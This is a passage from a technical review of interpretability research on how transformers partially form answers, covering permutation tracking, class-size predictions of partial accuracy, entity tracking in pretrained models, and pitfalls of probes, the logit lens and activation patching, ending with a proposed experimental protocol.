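The two groups of models also made different errors. All of them were almost perfect up to some sequence length, after which accuracy fell steeply. In associative models, accuracy on parity and on the exact order fell below 98% at the same length. Parity-associative models still got the parity right on sequences too long for them to track exactly. They also generalised less well overall, which suggests that their method for finding the rest of the answer is fragile.

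A similar difference appeared during training. Parity-associative models first learned the parity over all 100 steps and only then learned the exact order over longer and longer sequences. Associative models improved on both at the same time.

### Why the same training can produce either method

Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined whether a model became associative or parity-associative. The type of model and its starting weights influenced the outcome more than its size did. GPT-2 models split about evenly, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models usually became associative if they had been pretrained, and parity-associative if they started from random weights.

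Li and colleagues could also influence whether a model became associative or parity-associative. Models that first learned to predict only the parity of the result later became parity-associative, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Models that started from random weights always became associative if they first learned to predict the next item in artificial documents made up of reorderings with uneven frequencies. Predicting uniformly random reorderings did not have this effect, and neither did starting with short sequences, after which two of five models became associative and three became parity-associative.

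In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained models with the Pythia-160M design from random weights. For permutations of three objects, they used eight sets of starting weights at each of four depths and checked the models after 10,000 training steps. At each depth, between five and seven of the eight models had learned parity first. The median model tracked the exact order up to about position 6 or 7 with three layers, 9 with four, 15 with seven and 39 with twelve. An ideal associative model would reach position 8 with three layers and 16 with four, and could cover the whole sequence with seven. After 10,000 steps, the deeper models fell well short of these limits.

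### Class size predicts partial accuracy

A model that knows only the parity of three objects' order has three possible orders left, so it should be right a third of the time. Zhang and Li extend this reasoning to other classes of states. They trained small four-layer transformers to track reorderings and other moves that can be combined, such as turns and flips of a square.

One of their tasks, called A4, uses only the 12 even reorderings of four objects. Parity doesn't help here because every result is even, but another property can play the same role. Four objects can form two pairs in three ways: AB and CD, AC and BD, or AD and BC. An even reordering moves these three pairings around a cycle by zero, one or two places. When the model combines reorderings, the numbers of places add up modulo 3, so the order of the reorderings doesn't affect the total. This total divides the 12 possible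 results into three classes of four.

A model that finds the right class and then guesses among its f members should be right one time in f. On sequence positions 17–100, the A4 model found the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact order 24.98% of the time. It divided its probability almost evenly among the four members of the class and gave 0.05% to orders outside it.

The prediction held for other tasks, without any fitted parameter:

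| Task | Possible states | Class size f | 1/f | Exact accuracy when the class is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of a square (D4) | 8 | 2 | 50.0% | 49.95–50.05% |
| Three objects (S3) | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.32–33.39% |
| Four objects, even reorderings (A4) | 12 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.00–25.02% |
| A group of 24 matrices, SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| Four objects (S4) | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.30–8.36% |
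| Five objects (S5) | 120 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.65–1.66% |

A4 and SL(2,3) both have three classes, but their class sizes differ by a factor of two, and so do their accuracies. In a control task where the order of the moves doesn't affect the result, each class has one member, and the same kind of model was 99.26% accurate.

These partial answers appear in the model's output as well as at a middle layer. Linear probes on the last layer of the A4 models identified the correct class more than 99.9% of the time, but the correct member of that class only 24.85% of the time, which is about chance. The probes could have missed information stored in another form.

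### What a model can find without using order

The classes in the table contain exactly the information that a model can recover from its inputs while ignoring their order. A class can be computed from the number of times each move occurs, because its contributions simply add up. Zhang and Li prove that, with three or more steps, nothing finer is always recoverable:

1. Take three moves x, y and z. An order-blind model must give the same output for x, y, z as for x, z, y, because the two sequences contain the same moves.
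2. If the order of y and z matters, the two sequences lead to different states. The model therefore can't distinguish those states.
3. By choosing different moves for x, one can repeat this argument from every starting state. The resulting pairs of indistinguishable states link all the members of a class.

On short sequences, an order-blind model can still do better than 1/f. If every move leaves the objects in place, for instance, the result is certain. For random reorderings of three objects, the best possible order-blind accuracy is 63.4% after three steps, 38.5% after eight and 33.5% after 17. In general, Zhang and Li prove that the advantage over 1/f after t steps is at most

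(1 − 1/f) × √((t + 3) / 2^(t+1))

when the moves are random and equally likely. The advantage therefore disappears quickly as the sequence gets longer.

The trained models tracked the exact state for the first few steps of a sequence, so they used the order of the moves there. Beyond that point, shuffling the earlier moves barely changed their outputs, with an average change of at most 0.016 bits in 28 models across seven tasks. Much longer training didn't necessarily help. After five million updates, a model for four objects tracked only the first nine positions exactly. On later positions, it found the parity 99.67% of the time and the exact order in 8.28% of those cases, about the one in twelve expected from guessing among orders with the right parity.

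One possible reason is that training signals cancel. If two sequences lead to different members of the same class but the model responds to both in the same way, each example pushes the model to raise the score of a different member, and on average neither gains. In an A4 model, the part of the gradient that distinguishes members of a class peaked at position 5 and fell to 1.63% of that peak by position 40. Zhang and Li altered the gradients directly, but this didn't extend the part of the sequence that the model tracked exactly, so it remains unclear whether cancellation keeps models at this level.

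Some partial solutions depend on the order of the steps. In one run on four objects, with only odd reorderings as inputs, a transformer tracked how the three ways to split the objects into two pairs were rearranged. There are six such rearrangements, each corresponding to four states. When the model got the rearrangement right, it also got the exact state right 25.01% of the time, again one in f.

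Recurrent networks, which update an internal state one step at a time, passed through more varied classes between training checkpoints, rather than between layers. In one set of runs on five objects, three networks first learned only parity, then parity and the location of one object, then parity and the locations of two. Two of the three went on to track the exact order.

### Counts before parity

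A model's answer can depend on parity even if parity isn't readable early. Zhang and Li found an example in small transformers that tracked a square through quarter-turns and flips. The square's final orientation depends only on whether three counts are odd or even: the number of turns, the number of flips, and the number of turns at even positions in the sequence. Turn, flip, turn has the same effect as a single flip, because the flip reverses the direction of the second turn. Turn, turn, flip contains the same moves but leaves the square half a turn further round. Only the third count differs between these sequences, since the first has no turns at even positions and the second has one.

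Three-layer models learned this task with more than 99.9% accuracy. At the input to the last layer, linear regressions recovered the running counts of turns and flips, and of turns at odd and even positions, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. The parities of those counts could not be decoded above chance until the final layer. This matches the counting route for bit strings.

Patching supported this explanation. The researchers changed one move at an odd position and one at an even position, then copied only the odd-position hidden states from the changed sequence into the original run. The output moved towards the answer that the odd change alone would give. If each position had stored the state of the square so far, the effect would have depended on which change came later, and some outputs would have reflected both changes.

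Adding a third move that leaves the square unchanged makes the task harder. The extra move shifts later turns between odd and even positions, so the formula no longer works. Zhang and Li prove that no other formula that weights moves only by their position works either. Models trained with this extra move tracked the square exactly for only 23 to 26 steps.

If we used only a parity probe on these models, the answer would seem to form suddenly in the last layer, even though the information needed to compute it was readable earlier. In the parity-associative models, by contrast, parity becomes readable while much of the answer is still missing.

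### Entity tracking in pretrained models

The models that track reorderings and squares learned their tasks through training, so their weights contain the rule. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied pretrained language models without further training. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, then give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model then has to complete "Box 1 contains the". The main tests include no worked examples, so the model must rely on the descriptions and instructions alone.

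If a model applied the changes one after another across its layers, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such sequence in CodeLlama-13B, a model specialised in code. Probes could read the earlier contents at around the same layers as the final contents, but less accurately. This would be expected if the model represented only the final contents, because successive contents overlap. They also ran these probes on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and conclude that language models gather the relevant changes in parallel.

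CodeLlama-13B also did not track the contents of all the boxes as it processed the text. At the last token, probes predicted which box held each mentioned object with less than 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%). Probes predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast.

The result differs from the layer-by-layer build-up that Li and colleagues found, but so do the tasks. A prompt about boxes names every object that could be in the answer, and each change names the objects it affects. The model can often collect the names linked to a box and suppress those that have left it, without working out the contents after each change. This method doesn't work for a sequence of reorderings, because the effect of each step depends on where the earlier steps put the objects.

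The models' low accuracy also weakens the comparison. With this type of prompt, CodeLlama-13B listed the full contents of a non-empty box correctly in at most 28.5% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 26% to 56%, depending on the number of changes. A model that tracked the boxes reliably might use a different method.

Some of the models' mistakes fit the parallel account. Tang and colleagues found that "Remove the hat from Box 0" marks the hat for suppression regardless of the box. When the question was about Box 3, which did contain the hat, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out 84% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 49%. Erasing the mark at a single layer restored the hat in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures. The models differed more when a prompt removed an object and later put it in another box, so the order of the two changes mattered. CodeLlama-13B left the object out 62% of the time and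 Llama-3.1-70B 1%.

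## How partial formation is detected and what can imitate it

If a probe can decode the parity of an answer at layer 12 of a model but the exact number only at layer 20, the answer may be partially formed at layer 12, meaning that the model computes the parity first and the rest later. A model that never uses the parity at layer 12 could produce the same probe results. Probes, the logit lens and patching are all subject to errors of this kind, and each needs its own check.

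### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can learn something that the language model doesn't compute. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a control task that gives each word a random label, the same one everywhere the word appears. A probe can solve this task only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe.

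Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Differences in accuracy across layers may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can memorise labels from each layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best way to solve a control task is pure memorisation, so the task looks little like real language. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control closer to the real task, which shuffles the real labels among states from the same position in a chain of reasoning. For in-context rules, one could shuffle "odd" and "even" among prompts that share a and b. A probe that only recognises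 the rule y = 2x + 4 would do equally well on the shuffled labels, because that rule's answers are all even.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models encode properties their task doesn't require, and that a probe beat chance even on a property distributed as random noise. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's state into thousands of features, then ranked the features once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model was to them when choosing between "True" and "False". The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. Ablating features on both lists reversed up to 27% of the model's answers, while ablating features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and ablating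 random features reversed 1%.

A common follow-up is to delete the probe's direction and see whether the model gets worse. Yuhang Jiang's *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows why this test can fail. If a model stores parity in two places and the probe uses one, deleting that one leaves the other intact. Jiang deleted the direction in small models trained on running parity, permutations and bracket depth, then fitted a new probe, which recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Hu and colleagues' removal of the parity direction for k has the same weakness, since k's last digit also determines its parity.

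Jiang instead deletes one direction after another until no linear probe can read the property better than chance, then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, against less than 3% for random directions. Deleting a property never did the most damage at the layer where it was most readable. This method can still miss a property that the model stores in a non-linear form.

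### XORs that are readable by accident

The answer to y = ax + b is odd when exactly one of ax and b is odd, so its parity is the XOR of their parities. The product ax is odd only when a and x are both odd. If XORs of simple features are readable in a model anyway, a parity probe could succeed before the model has computed the answer.

Representing two features, a and b, along separate directions doesn't make their XOR linearly readable. The four combinations of their values form the corners of a square. Opposite corners have the same XOR, so no straight line separates the two groups. A linear probe can reach at most 75% accuracy, for example by computing "a or b".

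The 2024 LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes a test on statements about cities. Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained "not". The XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" has no obvious use, and the author expected it to be unreadable, but a linear probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B classified it almost perfectly. After the author shuffled the model's weights, both features were still readable but accuracy on their XOR didn't exceed 75%, so the near-perfect result depends on what the model learned in training.

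The XOR signal doesn't appear everywhere. One reader tested the XOR of "Alice" and product-review sentiment in another model and got at most 75% accuracy, which "a or b" alone would explain. Others passed 75% in the small model Pythia-70M, but only at the last layer of one training checkpoint.

One reply suggests that models represent each feature slightly differently when the other is present. This would be enough to make their XOR readable, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2(a AND b), and the difference would provide a readable trace of a AND b. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that if few of m variables are active at once, roughly m^(2/3) neurons can make the AND of every pair readable, even though there are about m²/2 pairs.

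Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network only to output the ANDs of all pairs among 100 inputs. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups. Group A has positive weights on both inputs, B₁ on the first only, B₂ on the second only, and C on neither. Without the noise from other inputs, typical responses are:

| Inputs | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
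| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network reads out the AND as 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂). Newgas points out that other combinations of the same groups give any other truth table. For example, the XOR is 6.7(B₁ + B₂ − 2C), even though the network was not trained to compute it. The XOR weights are larger, so they amplify noise more.

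A probe for the parity of y = ax + b needs to be compared with a probe for an XOR that the task doesn't require, such as whether exactly one of a and x is odd. If the two probes are equally accurate at a layer, the parity probe's accuracy is no evidence that the answer has begun to form at that layer.

### Answers in another code

A wrong prediction from the logit lens may mean that the model hasn't computed the answer yet, or that it represents the answer in a form the unembedding matrix can't decode.

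Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found an example of the second case. They gave models a string of identical items and asked how many there were. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, they replaced the whole state at the last position with the state from a prompt with a different count. From layer 20 onwards, this usually made the model give the other prompt's count. Through layer 26, however, copying only the part of the state in the directions that the unembedding matrix uses for number tokens worked at most 6% of the time, while copying the rest worked 56–75% of the time. The answer moved into the number-token directions at layer 27. On such a model, the logit lens could show wrong guesses for several layers and then a sudden success, even though those earlier layers already contained the answer.

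The tuned lens corrects for such changes in encoding, but it is trained to predict the model's final output. Its readout of an early layer may therefore include computation that later layers usually do, and the trained readouts for linear regression might have the same problem. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens to avoid this, since they wanted to know how close each state already was to a readable answer.

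They also found that the last layers can hide an answer. On puzzles with ten family relations, the logit lens on intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning was right up to 50% of the time, while the model's final output was right 10% of the time. The final top token was often a row of underscores, perhaps because the prompts didn't use the format the model expects. Comparing only the valid answers with one another avoids this problem.

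### Copied answers

If both prompts in a patching experiment end with the same query, the normalised logit difference is 1 whether the copied state holds the rule or the finished answer. To tell the two apart, the prompt that receives the state needs a different query. Jiang and colleagues found that states lose the rule as the answer becomes readable, so the risk of confusing the two grows with depth.

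A successful patch in a late layer may show even less. At the last layer, Dai and Fan could change the count in five of six models by copying only the output directions for number tokens. The same patch worked when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt or look one up in a list. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, copying the whole state became reliable at layer 68 for counting and repeating, and at layer 65 for looking up. A sharp rise in patching scores at that depth shows that a number has reached the output, whether the model counted, repeated it or looked it up.

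### Smooth averages of sharp jumps

Suppose the estimates for three inputs are each off by 12 until they jump to the exact answer, at layers 10, 12 and 14 respectively.

| After layer | Error, input 1 | Error, input 2 | Error, input 3 | Mean error | Share exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 67% |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

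The mean error falls in steps from 12 to 0, as it would under gradual refinement, although no input ever had an error of 8 or 4. With hundreds of inputs that jump at more varied layers, the mean falls smoothly.

The spread of errors at a single layer reveals the jumps. Here the errors form two clusters, at 0 and 12, whereas refinement would produce one cluster that moves towards zero. Another check is to align the inputs' curves at their jumps before averaging them. The jump layers should then come from a separate set of measurements, because aligning noisy curves at their largest rise produces a jump in the average even when the individual curves have none.

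Recording only the top answer can make a smooth change look like a jump. Dai and Fan blended the last-layer states for two different counts in varying proportions. In every model, the answer switched at about the halfway point. A smooth change would also produce this switch, so they looked at the scores of all the number tokens. Among 79 blends where some number lay between the two answers, a number more than two away from both scored highest in only one. A single estimate sliding from one count to the other should have passed through the numbers in between.

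### A count that is readable but not in control

The same study gives the clearest case of information that can be read from a model's state but doesn't determine its output. Dai and Fan fitted linear readouts of the count in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. At all four depths they examined, the readouts predicted held-out counts with R² between 0.94 and 0.999. They then moved the state at the last position along the direction that encodes the count. The answer almost never changed, even though in one model the edit was more than half as large as the real difference between the two states.

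They also copied states between prompts with different counts. At the last layer, copying the whole state changed the answer to the other prompt's count in 20 of 20 trials for every model, judged by the answer's first token. Copying everything except the linear coordinate worked about as well, while copying only the coordinate didn't work at any depth. The coordinate accounts for only 3–9% of the squared difference between two such states, so the result shows that it doesn't carry the answer at that position, but not what does.

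When Dai and Fan shifted the count at every item in the string, from the middle layers onwards, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift in three of the six models. Those models use the count at the positions where they accumulate it, but not its linear copy at the last position. An edit at one position can therefore miss information that the model uses elsewhere.

The readings also resembled partial formation. In early layers, a probe for the count's last digit often predicted a neighbouring digit, as it would if the state held only a rough size. The digit became clearer in the second half of the layers, where the probe reached 61–85% accuracy in three models. Yet changing this digit code where it was strongest had no effect on the answer. Rotating the period-10 wave at the last layer changed at most 6 of 180 answers per model, and never to the intended number. The digit directions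 did carry the answer in Gemma 4 26B, but only at the last layer. The probes alone would have suggested that the model finds the size first and the last digit later.

### Cutting off the examples

A different kind of test removes access to the examples partway through the model. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, gave models five translated sentences and a new one to translate. They blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards, and repeated this for every layer. If the translation is still good when the block starts at layer 16, the model has already moved what it needs from the examples to other positions.

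Translation from English into French reached full quality when the block started at about layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B, and between layers 15 and 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B. In the Llama models, quality rose from almost nothing to nearly its maximum within a few layers. But it rose gradually when Llama 2 wrote code, a task it did badly, so a gradual curve may reflect weak performance rather than refinement.

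The method shows when a model no longer depends on the examples, but not what form the rule has at that point. For the task y = 2x + 3, one could block the examples from a given layer onward, repeat this for each starting layer, and score the size and parity of the answers. If the model picks up the doubling before the offset, some starting layers should give answers near 2x with no reliable parity.

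### How well tasks separate

Jiang and colleagues measured how distinct a model's states are for different tasks. For two tasks, the measure is

(v₁ + v₂) / (2d²)

where v₁ and v₂ are the average squared distances of the states from their own task's mean, and d is the distance between the two means. The full measure adds this up over all pairs of tasks. If v₁ and v₂ are both 4 and d is 4, the value is 0.25, and doubling d lowers it to 0.0625.

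In several families of models, the measure fell through the earlier layers and rose through the later ones. The researchers call these stages compression and expansion, which correspond to the rule-forming and answer-forming layers. The measure was lowest at the layer whose state worked best when moved into another prompt, so researchers can use it to find that layer without patching.

A low value doesn't show which property separates the tasks. To study parity, one could compute the measure separately for rules that differ only in whether b is odd and for rules that differ only in the size of b.

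### Comparison with exact partial answers

The strictest test is to calculate in advance how well a model could perform with only part of the solution, then check whether a layer performs exactly that well. Zhang and Li's class sizes made this test possible for the outputs of models that track permutations. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, applied the idea layer by layer.

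The models learned to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar with eight possible tokens. Three levels of rules expand each symbol into two or three others, which gives every sentence a tree structure. If every symbol expands into three, the two preceding tokens leave about two candidates for the last one, so the lowest loss achievable from those two tokens is about ln 2, or 0.69. Applying higher-level rules brings in more distant tokens and excludes more candidates. Parley calculated the lowest possible loss for each number of levels.

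When all the training sentences had the same tree, a probe after layer k of a three-layer model could match the best loss for k levels of the tree. When the trees varied, models with 6 and 12 layers instead encoded the most abstract symbols by the middle layer, and the prediction then improved step by step through the second half of the layers.

Many processes produce a falling loss curve, but few would match values calculated beforehand. However, these results come from probes without interventions, so they don't show that later layers use the information the probes found. The losses are also averaged over many sentences, so the steady improvement in the second half could hide jumps that happen at different layers in different sentences.

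Exact partial scores are easy to calculate when the answer is a number. If a state narrows the answer to eight consecutive numbers, all equally likely, the lowest possible loss is 3 bits. If the state also gives the parity, four numbers remain and the lowest possible loss is 2 bits.

### Harder inputs and later layers

Jump layers would vary systematically if harder inputs needed more layers. In April 2026, Curth and colleagues reported limited evidence of this in pretrained models. In four of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains of family relations than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. In patching experiments, information about a changed relation usually began to spread to other tokens at an earlier layer when the story was longer, so the models used more layers to combine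 it.

The evidence was clearer after further training on the puzzles. When the researchers updated all the weights, accuracy rose at later layers for harder puzzles, but the models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When they trained only small matrices added to the attention parts, the logit-lens curves rose at similar depths for all chain lengths, although patching still showed that harder puzzles used more layers.

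Earlier work had found no such link between difficulty and depth. Curth and colleagues suspect that that work defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. For numerical rules, averaging over prompts that mix easy and hard sums could also produce a smooth curve, so each level of difficulty should have its own curve.

### A protocol for y = ax + b

The following experiment on Llama-3-8B would combine these checks.

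1. Draw a from 1 to 4, b from 0 to 49 and x from 10 to 99, independently of one another. Each has equal numbers of odd and even values, half of the answers are odd, and every answer is a single token.
2. At each layer, fit probes for the size and parity of the answer, and test them on rules and answers that played no part in the fitting. Compare the parity probe with one for an XOR that the task doesn't need.
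3. Patch the state at the last position between prompts that differ in one property, one layer at a time.
4. Score size and parity separately for every input, using the probabilities of all the numbers as well as the top answer.
5. Repeat the measurements after ablating the heads that matter most, together with any backups, since self-repair can hide the damage.

With y = 2x + 3 and the query 28 as the starting point, these rules make suitable partners:

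| Partner rule | Its answer at 28 | What differs from 59 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2x + 4 | 60 | parity, and size by only one |
| y = 2x + 43 | 99 | size only |
| y = 2x + 44 | 100 | size and parity |
| y = x + 31 | 59 | nothing, although the rule differs |

The last partner prompt helps test whether a state carries the rule or the answer. If its state is inserted into a prompt with the query 40 and no examples, the model should output 71 if the rule was copied and 59 if the answer was copied. With a state from the y = 2x + 3 prompt, it should output 83 for the rule and 59 for the answer.

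The three accounts predict different results:

| Measurement | Gradual refinement | Formation at one depth | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores by layer for one input | size error shrinks steadily, parity settles last | size and parity become exact together | one is settled while the other is still open |
| Patching the 59 state into the 100 prompt | answers in between, such as 80, with unreliable parity | 100 up to some layer, then 59 | at some layers, size from one prompt and parity from the other |
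| Ablation | larger errors, with parity the first to fail | the whole answer fails or forms later | one score falls and the other holds |

A few answers of 58 or 60 after patching wouldn't be enough evidence that the answer forms in separate parts, because a slightly inaccurate estimate also produces them. The parity would have to come from the same prompt in nearly every trial, as it did when Li and colleagues patched between permutations of different parity.

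The protocol could also show whether the model calculates ax exactly and adds b later. If it does, the parity at some layer would be that of ax, so it would be wrong whenever b is odd and right otherwise.
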